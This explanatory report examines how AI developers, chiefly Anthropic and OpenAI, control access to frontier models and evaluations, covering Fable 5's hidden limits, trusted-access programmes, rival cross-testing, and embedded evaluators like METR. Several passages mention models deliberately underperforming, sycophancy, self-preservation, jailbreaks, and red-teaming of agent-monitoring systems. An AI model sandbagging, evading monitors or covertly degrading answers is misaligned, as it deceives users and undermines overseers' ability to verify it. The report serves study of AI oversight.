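# When an interested party controls access to AI models or AI evaluations

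## When is someone who controls access to AI an interested party?

A handful of companies build the most capable AI models, called frontier models. They mostly keep these models on computers they control, so anyone who wants to use, test or criticise one needs permission. An evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's safety claims. A gatekeeper is anyone who can grant, refuse, limit or withdraw access to a model or to the material an evaluator needs. A gatekeeper who stands to gain or lose from that decision is an interested party.

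Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the company's restricted model, Claude Mythos 5.1, is less likely than its predecessor to ignore explicit constraints while pursuing a user's goals. Suppose a university researcher who studies AI safety doubts this and wants to run an independent test. Anthropic sells the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable, but with stronger safeguards that hand some cybersecurity and biology requests to a different model, so a test of Fable would partly measure the safeguards.

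The researcher applies for access to Mythos. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* describes a scheme for safety researchers that normally offers $1,000 of free credit on standard models and no access to nonpublic ones. Anthropic keeps those for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships". It may reject an application for any reason, and it doesn't explain rejections because it receives thousands of applications a month. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) had named two routes to Mythos, one for cybersecurity and one for biomedical research. The researcher's project fits neither of these trusted-access programmes, which give approved users a model or abilities withheld from the public.

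Anthropic may have good reasons to refuse a researcher access. Refusing would also avoid the risk that the researcher publicly contradicts the company, and the researcher cannot see how much that risk influenced the decision.

### Five powers over access

The most obvious power of someone who controls access to AI is deciding who gets it. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Access is valuable to those who want it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get an earlier version of Mythos. Whoever controls access can also grant it but limit how long it lasts. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models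 For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Whoever controls access can also weaken what the applicant receives. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in the system card (the document in which a developer describes a model's testing and risks) that the model would perform worse on requests about building frontier language models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the card's description of the methods, which included altering the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity, without notifying the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, it told Fortune (2026) that it would make the limits visible. Evaluators had a wider problem with the release, according to *Claude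 Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, because professional testers could not readily tell whether they were getting the full-strength model or a lesser one under the same name.

Developers can also make a model look better by submitting a different version for testing. Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model for conversational style and submitted it to LM Arena, a public leaderboard, although it differed substantially from the version Meta released. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes this case and another that involves the power to choose and pay the evaluator. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems for testing AI, and could see most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems did not know this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance. OpenAI may not have misused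 the problems, but readers of the score could not rule it out. Developers can have even more control over formal audits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes assessments that passed as external although the developer picked the assessor, paid for the work, set its scope and in some cases could veto negative results.

Even after all this, an evaluator may still not control the report. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that assesses frontier models, examined internal Anthropic data to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public before publication. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. It had also kept the right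 to disclose that material had been redacted, which readers would not otherwise have known, and whether its findings depended on that material.

The last power is deciding appeals. OpenAI vets people who want to use its models for security work. In a forum thread titled *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a support agent told a rejected applicant that the scheme allowed no retries or appeals and that staff could not say why the check had failed, though this is only one customer's experience. Anthropic does review its own account bans on request. It counted about 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals for the second half of 2025, a reversal rate near 3%. The rate could be low because the bans were accurate or because reviewers seldom overrule their colleagues, and the counts don't show which.

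A gatekeeper with several of these powers can use one to limit what it grants through another, as METR found when deep access came with redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which each company could leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers usually grant deep access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. An announcement that a company "worked with external evaluators" therefore doesn't establish who chose them, what they tested or who had final approval of the text.

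### Gatekeepers and their stakes

In the researcher's case, the gatekeeper is the developer under test. Its most obvious stake is its reputation, since a bad result embarrasses it. It also has a commercial stake, because customers and investors read safety findings. A gatekeeper can also be a competitor. Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to develop competing models, and the limits on Fable 5 were partly meant to enforce that rule, so an AI company that wants to use Claude in its research is asking a competitor for a tool. When the gatekeeper is a government, its stake may be political, including military and diplomatic aims. After Washington and Anthropic clashed publicly over military use of Claude, Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* noted a worry that officials could use model reviews and export controls to discipline companies as well as for safety.

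One organization can fit more than one of these categories. Anthropic is the developer under test when METR evaluates its models, and a competitor when another laboratory wants access to them. A government may be a large customer of the firm it regulates. Whether a gatekeeper is an interested party in a particular decision depends on who is asking and what the gatekeeper would gain or lose by agreeing.

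A stake can bias a gatekeeper towards approval as well as refusal. The problem researchers face is an adverse stake, meaning an interest opposed to the applicant's. A paying customer or a political ally faces a gatekeeper biased in their favour. Brundage and colleagues describe a "structural conflict of interest" inside AI companies, where the people competing on speed and market position also judge whether a system is too risky to release. This puts pressure on safety staff to narrow their checks or sign off early.

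Someone is an interested party because of their position, whether or not they are honest. An honest company that refuses a researcher access for good reasons is as much an interested party as a dishonest one.

### Why restrict access at all?

If access were harmless, nobody would need a gatekeeper. It is not harmless, and most of the standard reasons for restriction are good ones.

The first worry is misuse. A model that finds flaws in software helps both those who repair them and those who exploit them, so Anthropic lets the public use Fable 5.1 to discover vulnerabilities but not to write attacks that use them. Evaluators often need more access than the public gets. They may ask for a "helpful-only" version, which does not refuse requests, to find out the worst a model can do. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator could use such a version to mount a cyberattack.

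Developers also fear the theft of model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. A thief can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Even without theft, deep access can expose trade secrets. An evaluator who sees log-probabilities (the model's scores for each possible next piece of text) can infer details of the model's size and design, and one who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them.

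Privacy is a separate matter, because the people at risk are usually third parties. For example, testing a lending system for discrimination might require personal data about loan applicants, according to *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) by NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy. NTIA concluded that the security and privacy risks made it necessary to vet researchers before giving them access to some parts of a system.

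A developer that hesitates to give secrets to a small nonprofit can cite real security incidents. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that they obtained nothing sensitive in either case, but it called both incidents near-misses.

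The word "security" can also cover a developer's own interests. Charnock and colleagues' list of the security risks of deeper access includes reputational damage to the company if worrying model behaviour became public. A leaked method for bypassing safeguards endangers other people, whereas an embarrassing but accurate finding mostly hurts the developer and may well help everyone else. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities, is similarly ambiguous. Anthropic calls it a safety risk because the copier can release the abilities without adequate safeguards, but the copy may also be a cheaper competitor.

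Precautions can reduce many of the real risks. Charnock and colleagues suggest interfaces that allow deep testing without releasing the weights, accounts that expire automatically, and on-site rooms for reading sensitive documents, all of which have precedents in other industries. They think these measures can probably contain the danger, though setting them up takes staff time that a company may not have.

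### A small model of the decision

Let B be the benefit to society of admitting an applicant, p the probability that access leads to harm, and H the size of that harm. A neutral gatekeeper, who counts everyone's gains and losses equally, admits the applicant if B is greater than the expected harm, pH.

When a developer decides whether to grant access to its model, it counts only its own share of the benefits and harms, plus whatever it would lose to competition or criticism. If it would bear a fifth of any harm, for example, it counts only a fifth of that harm.

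| | Safety researcher | Paying customer |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to society (B) | 10 | 4 |
| Expected harm (pH) | 5 | 5 |
| **Neutral gatekeeper** | 10 − 5 = 5, admits | 4 − 5 = −1, refuses |
| Developer's own gain | 1 | 3 |
| Developer's share of the harm | 1 | 1 |
| Developer's loss to competition or criticism | 3 | 0 |
| **Developer** | 1 − 1 − 3 = −3, refuses | 3 − 1 = 2, admits |

The developer gets both cases wrong, turning away a researcher whose work is worth the risk and admitting a customer whose work is not. People who worry about self-interested gatekeepers tend to think of one of these errors, and a remedy for one can make the other worse. If a law made the developer pay for all of the harm, the developer would correctly refuse the customer (3 − 5 = −2), but it would be even less willing to admit the researcher (1 − 5 − 3 = −7).

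The loss of 3 may not be purely private. If faster rivals make AI development more dangerous, helping them harms everyone, and a neutral gatekeeper should count that harm too. Counting it would not change the answer in this example, since 10 − 5 − 3 still leaves 2. With some other numbers it would, and real cases depend on whether a neutral gatekeeper should count such a loss.

The Anthropic redactions are such a case. A committee of the British House of Commons asked the company to explain them. Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, gave two reasons in a letter dated 4 December 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026): the material was highly commercially sensitive, and it could accelerate other AI developers. The first reason concerns a loss to Anthropic. The second may concern a harm to the public, or it may be the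 same commercial loss in other words. White accepted that withholding the material "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic was unusually candid in giving both reasons, but an outsider still cannot tell whether either would have been enough alone.

Most applicants learn less than the committee did. If our researcher hears only that access would pose a security risk, the researcher can't tell whether the gatekeeper weighed B against pH and found the risk too high or feared the results. To check, the researcher would have to estimate p and H, and the gatekeeper usually holds the information needed to do that.

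This problem has a partial solution. Suppose the researcher offers to work in a secure room on the developer's premises, which brings the expected harm close to zero. A gatekeeper concerned only with security should now agree. The developer in the table still refuses, because 1 − 0 − 3 = −2. If a gatekeeper refuses even when offered every reasonable precaution, that is some evidence of another motive. The evidence is weak, since the developer may lack the staff to supervise the visit or may know of a danger that the precautions miss.

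Courts and auditors have long dealt with interested decision-makers, and three of their ideas apply here. Recusal means stepping aside from a decision because of a stake in its outcome, so somebody other than Anthropic would decide on the researcher's application. Equality of arms is the fair-trial rule against putting either side at a substantial disadvantage in presenting its case. Under this rule, Anthropic would still decide, but the test would be whether the researcher can examine Mythos nearly as well as the staff whose claim is in dispute. Auditor independence, as Brundage and colleagues use the idea, means that the auditor is a third party free from commercial or political influence. This would apply to the researcher too, who might be hoping for a job at Anthropic or a competitor.

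## What happens when AI companies decide what their rivals may use?

AI companies often pay to use competitors' models, to write code or to see how their own products compare. The seller then has to decide how much to help a rival. Anthropic made the best-documented decision of this kind in June 2026, when it limited what Claude Fable 5 would do for people building AI models.

### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

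Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June with a 319-page system card. One paragraph of the card described limits on requests "targeting frontier LLM development" (LLM stands for large language model). Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, reproduced the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. Anthropic's examples of this work were pretraining pipelines (the software for the first and largest stage of training), the infrastructure that spreads training over many chips, and the design of those chips. Anthropic argued that using Fable 5 itself to enforce its ban on building competing models would avoid helping the developers most willing to break the ban.

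Users see a notice when Fable 5 sends a cybersecurity or biology request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, but the limits on AI development came with no such notice.

Anthropic expected the affected 0.03% of traffic to come mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, so the limits could have a large effect on those organisations despite the small effect overall. If 0.1% of customers sent all the affected requests, and each sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would affect 30% of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1). AI developers probably send far more traffic than the average customer, and at ten times the average the share would be 3%.

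Anyone could read about the policy in the system card, so the reports that call it undisclosed are only half right. But a customer who had read the card still could not tell whether a poor answer was an ordinary mistake or had been deliberately weakened. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* traces the distrust to this uncertainty, which left many in the field feeling they could never rely on Fable for research. Even people whose requests Anthropic never touched could therefore come to doubt the answers they received.

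The protest began within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the critics included open-source researchers and AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the company "anti-science". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's own effort to build an AI scientist, argued that concentrating these abilities slows scientific progress. Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect said it felt as if Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research (The Decoder, *Claude Fable 5*).

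A day after the release, Anthropic apologised for having "made the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the limits visible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), revised on 11 June, describes the replacement. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request now goes to an Opus model, and a notice names the model that answered. When other companies' software sends a flagged request through the API, it gets a refusal with a reason, but its developers can choose to have an Opus model answer instead.

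In the explanation that Willison reproduces, Anthropic said it started with hidden limits because they could be narrower, which let it release Fable 5 quickly with very few false alarms. A visible limit has to be robust, because people can probe it until they find a way round it, and building a robust one takes time. Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms, and so have more legitimate work blocked, while it refined the new, visible limits. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

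Visible limits still complicate independent testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to learn which model they had scored. Testers who used the API had to either count a refusal as a failure or retry the question on Opus 4.8, and neither method measures the ability of Fable 5 alone.

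The hidden version lasted only days, but on 27 November 2026 EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* presented it as current, citing the June card. By then Anthropic had released Fable 5.2, which has different limits. *AI providers have already used their control over access* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an article bylined to an AI model, ChatGPT-6, describes them. Anthropic routes a narrow category of requests to an older model, Opus 5, and says this routing is visible to users. During training, it also deliberately limited the new model's improvement in the research skills that could most directly speed up frontier development, such as optimising software for AI chips and improving the design of language models. Anthropic said that performance in those areas was roughly at the level of Opus 5.5, and that it had not limited traditional machine learning or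 interpretability research, the study of how models work inside.

A limit built in during training is the same for every user, so Anthropic no longer has to single out particular requests for a worse answer. But without a switch, no notice can appear. Users know from the announcement that the model is weaker at some kinds of work, but they have no stronger version to compare it with.

A more serious suspicion is that a model might secretly produce defective research. METR looked for this in November. According to Hetzscholdt, it found frequent refusals on a handful of AI research tasks but no meaningful cases of deliberate underperformance, although its methods could miss a decision the model never put into words.

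### Safety or competition?

Anthropic says it worries that AI can speed up AI research. In the revised card it wrote that Fable 5 could accelerate other developers whose systems would be as risky as its own, perhaps "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It admitted it was unsure how severe this risk was. Anthropic had raised the same worry in a risk report in February, before the quarrel. Critics thought Anthropic was handicapping its competitors. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* described the policy as a response to rivals, especially in China, who might use Claude to build competing models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument "that AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs".

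The available evidence doesn't settle how much Fable 5 could have helped a rival. In the same card, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its own pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model, before its release and judged that it probably could not reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Neither finding rules out a smaller speed-up. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster and were randomly assigned either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered only one task, and a flagged user in June would have fallen back to Opus 4.8, which may be closer to Fable 5 than Opus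 4.6 is. Still, the safety worry is plausible, and it has become more so. In an evaluation published in November, METR (2026) called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results.

Even if the danger is real, we can't tell from that why Anthropic acted, because a company that only wanted to hold back its competitors would have chosen the same policy. Exceptions could help distinguish the two motives, since a company worried about reckless developers could vet applicants and exempt the careful ones. Anthropic does this for cybersecurity and biology, but by November it had named no such process for AI development. If Anthropic refused an exemption to a competitor that applied with equally strong safeguards, competition would become the more likely explanation, though not a certain one. Anthropic could reply that it had no way to verify the competitor's safeguards,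 or that faster progress by one careful company puts pressure on all the others.

Anthropic's own use of its models is harder to interpret. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic allowed itself to use its best model for frontier research while hindering others, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. Both a company seeking dominance and one that sincerely thought itself safer than its rivals would behave this way. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* summarises an essay in which Anthropic favoured having the option to slow or pause frontier development worldwide, but would not pause alone because that would let the "least cautious" catch up. The safety explanation would be much more credible if Anthropic put its own researchers under the limits it sets for rivals and let an outsider confirm this, because it would be giving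 up a real advantage.

Internal records would be the best evidence because they could show who proposed the limits, whether anyone estimated their effect on competitors, and which exceptions staff considered. Outsiders have only limited evidence, such as the wording of the revised card. It mostly refers to safeguards for "frontier LLM development", but one heading labels the earlier version "competitive use safeguards". That label may reflect how staff thought about the policy, or it may be shorthand for the clause in the terms of service.

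### Windsurf, OpenAI and the ban on building competitors

In 2025, Anthropic made two decisions about access to Claude without giving a safety reason. In June it cut back direct access for Windsurf, a company that sold an AI coding assistant, amid reports that OpenAI might buy it. Hetzscholdt recounts that Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan publicly named that prospect as a major reason. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice. After the sale to OpenAI fell through, another AI company, Cognition, bought Windsurf in July, and the newest Claude models returned to the product. Anthropic was reacting to who might own Windsurf, not to anything Windsurf's users had done.

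In August Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude through the API. It said that OpenAI's staff had used its coding tools before GPT-5 launched, in breach of terms that prohibit building a competing product. OpenAI replied that evaluating rival systems was standard in the industry and that its own API remained open to Anthropic. Anthropic said it would keep allowing access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. That exception is hard to apply because an engineer who runs Claude on a set of programming problems may be measuring a competitor or looking for ideas to copy, and the results are equally useful for both.

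The clause behind the OpenAI decision is common. OpenAI's own terms have long contained a similar ban on using its models' output to develop competing models. In a hostile blog post, *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, mkotlikov accuses Anthropic of hypocrisy over Anthropic's clause and its ban on distillation, because the company trained its models on the open internet. A company can reasonably stop others from copying its product, but "competing" is vague when the product can do almost any office work. A start-up that builds a coding assistant on Claude competes with Claude Code, so it has to guess whether Anthropic will apply the clause to it, and Anthropic benefits from a broad reading.

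When a supplier enforces a contract by cutting off a customer, the customer knows and can protest, sue or switch suppliers, although changing models may mean rebuilding software and repeating accuracy tests. The hidden limits of June 2026 would have enforced the same clause without the customer's knowledge, so it could not have responded in any of these ways.

Buying from a rival can also reveal what the buyer is working on. Anthropic stores Fable 5 prompts and answers for up to 30 days to run its safety checks, and for up to two years if it flags a violation. The Decoder reports that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the model because of this storage. This doesn't mean Anthropic searches competitors' prompts for business secrets, but competitors have to trust that it won't.

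A competition authority can sometimes overrule a supplier. When Meta changed the terms for WhatsApp's business interface, the European Commission ordered it to restore access for other companies' general-purpose AI assistants on the earlier terms until a final decision in the case. The order was based on a preliminary assessment and concerned a channel for reaching customers. It does not settle whether a developer must sell a frontier model to people who want to build a better one.

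### Two ways of handing out security models

When a company judges a model too dangerous for general release, it must still choose who gets it. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* describes how Anthropic and OpenAI handled this differently in spring 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave eleven large organisations and about forty more that run critical infrastructure an early version of Claude Mythos, along with $100 million in usage credits. Later that month OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for defensive security work, through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber.

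| | Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | Trusted Access for Cyber (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Basis for admission | Defending critical software; a formal application scheme came later | Vetting of security researchers and organisations, with an identity check |
| Number admitted | About 50 in April, more than 200 by June | Thousands |
| Appeal | No known appeal to an outsider | No known appeal to an outsider; a support agent told one applicant there was none at all |

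OpenAI's programme was far wider, but both companies decided for themselves who got access, although the White House objected to one planned expansion of Glasswing. Anthropic was slower to set up a formal procedure. According to Axios, it was still working in June on the programme that would determine who could use Mythos 5. Until then, a security firm seeking access could see what kind of partner Anthropic preferred, but had no rule it could show that it met. By November, Anthropic was directing organisations to verification programmes with application forms.

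Glasswing's first partners included Google and Microsoft, which build their own AI models, so Anthropic did not simply shut out competitors. But four of the eleven partners, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had invested in Anthropic or agreed to. Those investments may not be why they were chosen, since they run so much of the world's software that any sensible list would include them. The effect on smaller security vendors is harder to dismiss. The partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, so vendors left off the list had to compete against firms with a tool they couldn't buy.

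OpenAI's wider programme does not show that its motives were purer than Anthropic's. GPT-5.4-Cyber was weaker than Mythos at finding vulnerabilities, so admitting any one user carried less risk, and OpenAI stood to win customers whom Anthropic had turned away. Anthropic's short list also failed to keep Mythos secure, as a small group in a private online forum gained access without permission on the day of the announcement. Stanislav Fort, who founded the security company AISLE, then showed that eight much smaller models could detect a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as a discovery. This suggests the short list may have kept less from attackers than it seemed to. However, Fort has a business to promote, and it is easier to recognise a flaw someone has already found than to find it in a whole operating system.

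### The case for letting companies decide

In most industries a business may choose its customers, and the law requires it to supply a competitor only in special cases. Training a frontier model is extremely expensive. If competitors could freely use the model to catch up, developers would have less reason to spend the money, including on safeguards.

Companies also know more and can act sooner. Anthropic had tested Mythos before almost anyone outside had heard of it, and it gave defenders access on the day it announced the model. An outside panel would first have had to learn what the model could do, while attackers looked for the same flaws as defenders. Somebody also has to ration computing power. One of the White House's objections to a longer Glasswing list was that Anthropic lacked the capacity to serve more users without degrading the government's access.

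Defenders of company discretion can also argue that the market corrects mistakes. Security teams that Anthropic left out could apply to OpenAI, and angry customers got the Fable 5 policy reversed faster than any regulator could have. This argument is weaker for companies that want to build AI models, because the other leading suppliers have similar bans in their terms. It also depends on customers knowing what they are getting. The protest in June happened because Anthropic had described the hidden limits in its system card. A company that said nothing would probably have escaped protest, so other developers may have learned from the episode to disclose less. Market pressure would work better if a rule required developers to disclose such limits.

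### Rivals as testers

A company's self-interest can be useful when it is looking for faults in a rival's models. In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and each published its results on 27 August. Each company relaxed some of the external safeguards around its models so they would not interfere with the tests.

Anthropic examined four OpenAI models for traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. It judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned overall as its own models. The other two, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, cooperated more readily with simulated requests for harmful help. All the models tested from both companies, except o3, showed some sycophancy.

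OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both models did well when a user's instructions conflicted with higher-ranking ones, but they resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On factual questions designed to catch models making things up, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's models answered more often but also made more errors.

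Anthropic's praise for o3 is the most persuasive result, because it went against the company's interest. It also came from Anthropic's own tests, which should have favoured its models if staff had used similar tests to improve them. But the stakes were modest, because neither company was criticising the other's newest product. By the time the reports came out, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 4.1. The exercise also depended on goodwill. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude between the tests and the publication, and could decide whether to make an exception for safety evaluations.

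A rival has the skill and computing power to test a model properly, and a reason to look hard for faults. It also has a reason to exaggerate them, but the model's developer can rerun the tests and publish a rebuttal. Each company knows its own models will be tested in turn, which discourages unfair attacks.

The same knowledge could lead both companies to avoid publishing each other's flaws. Suppose a company gains G when it publishes a serious flaw in its rival's model and loses a larger amount, L, when the rival publishes a serious flaw in the company's model. In a single exchange, each does better by publishing, whatever the other does. Both then end up with G − L, a loss, but if neither had published, both would have ended up with zero.

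If the exchange is repeated, the companies can reach that silence without agreeing to it. Each stays quiet for as long as the other does, and publishes everything once the other breaks the silence. The company that breaks it gains G once and then loses L − G in every later round. If a company values each round at a fraction d of the one before, it does at least as well by staying quiet when d is at least G/L. With G = 1 and L = 3, this means valuing the next round at least a third as much as the present one.

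On these assumptions, a single exchange, like the one in 2025, encourages candour. A regular programme gives the companies more reason to be lenient, even though it sounds like a stronger safeguard. The calculation also assumes that nobody else would find the flaws. If an independent evaluator has similar access, the flaws may come out anyway, so the companies gain much less by keeping quiet.

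## How free is an evaluator that the AI company admits, pays and can edit?

An independent evaluator could expose flaws that rivals have reason to keep quiet about, but only if the company gives it access and lets it publish. Someone has to choose the evaluator, write the contract, decide what it may see, pay for the work and review the draft. When OpenAI's or Anthropic's models are evaluated, the company usually has a say in most of these decisions.

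How much say a company has over its outside evaluators varies. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from OpenAI's contracts with outside testers. In September 2026 Anthropic chose Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, an outside evaluator that works inside the company with access close to an employee's. In October Anthropic announced similar access for METR.

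| | OpenAI's outside testers (2025 terms) | Faculty at Anthropic | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who pays | OpenAI, unless the tester declines | Anthropic | METR's donors, though Anthropic supplies free use of its models |
| What the evaluator sees | Models meant for release; more if OpenAI agrees | Nearly what an employee sees | Nearly what an employee sees |
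| Who can change the report | OpenAI, which must approve it | Anthropic, if it treats Faculty as a new evaluator | Anthropic, by redaction only |

### Choosing and paying the evaluator

According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty will attack the models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend) and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. These are forecasts of each company's own spending, not a fee one will pay the other.

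Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company would prefer the money to come from governments or from a pooled fund, so that no company has to pay its own evaluator. Anthropic said it would pay because neither source existed yet. It deserves credit for admitting the problem, but a five-year spending plan suggests that this temporary arrangement may last.

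Accenture also has a stake that pooled funding would not remove. It is the largest user of Claude Code, and in December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. The companies want Accenture's clients to go from trying out AI to using it throughout their businesses. Accenture would lose consulting work if a report frightened those clients away from Claude, whoever paid for it.

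Anthropic says Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will inform the tests. Accenture also has reasons to be frank, since it relies on Claude too and its clients would blame it for a danger its evaluators missed. But clients would first have to learn of the missed danger, whereas losing a contract would hurt Accenture at once. The direct payment matters even if everyone at Faculty is honest. In one experiment, environmental auditors reported more accurately when the audited firms no longer picked and paid them.

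OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, in money or free use of its models, though some testers decline. The company says that no payment depends on the results. This rules out the most direct pressure, but a tester may still worry that a harsh report will keep it from being invited back.

METR has fewer financial conflicts of interest. It relies on donations, and its *Updates* record commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That is a lot for a nonprofit, but Anthropic expects to spend as much on evaluation capacity in a little over four months.

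In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants evaluators to have expertise and to be independent, meaning that they shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR does well on financial independence, but operational independence is harder because METR can't assess Anthropic's unreleased models unless Anthropic provides them. Faculty is part of Accenture, which could easily do without Anthropic's fees, but a team within Faculty that only evaluated Anthropic could not.

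METR also has personal ties to the industry. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre which hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that if METR had to meet the legal standard for financial auditors, it would probably have to recuse itself. That may be right, but few people can assess a frontier model, and many of them know one another. A strict rule could leave the work to independent evaluators who are much less able to spot a problem. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. That objection is harder to answer, and it applies to Faculty too.

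### What the evaluator may see

By default, OpenAI gives outside testers models that it intends to release. When it thought a safety question required more access, it has also provided early versions of a model and versions with fewer safeguards. Some testers have also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, which can reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming on a test. In other cases, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods instead of running their own tests. It did this for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, because few outsiders could afford to repeat the experiments. OpenAI recorded which of the reviewers' recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected the others.

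Anthropic went further with METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes company equipment, office space and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the six as they would to colleagues, and compares them to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison helps explain their access but is misleading about their power, because a bank can't remove its examiners.

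This kind of access can uncover things that nobody could find from outside. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, which it ran with an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

Even full access doesn't guarantee a good evaluation. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said at a conference in October that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require the model's weights. She added that evaluators who test only the model can miss how the software around it may let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

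### Who may edit the draft

Under OpenAI's 2025 contract extracts, testers can publish research only after OpenAI approves it in writing. Anything a tester learns from a model is also confidential if the model is still unreleased on the proposed publication date. A tester who finds a serious danger in an unreleased model therefore needs OpenAI's consent to warn the public before launch, when a warning would be most useful. OpenAI says it reviews drafts to protect confidential information and check facts.

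In practice, the cuts have sometimes been small. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR listed what it had redacted: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said the redactions didn't change METR's conclusions or tone. He thought company review was reasonable for a public report that METR didn't intend as formal oversight. That defence is weaker for embedded evaluators, because Anthropic wants them to verify that it is keeping its safety commitments.

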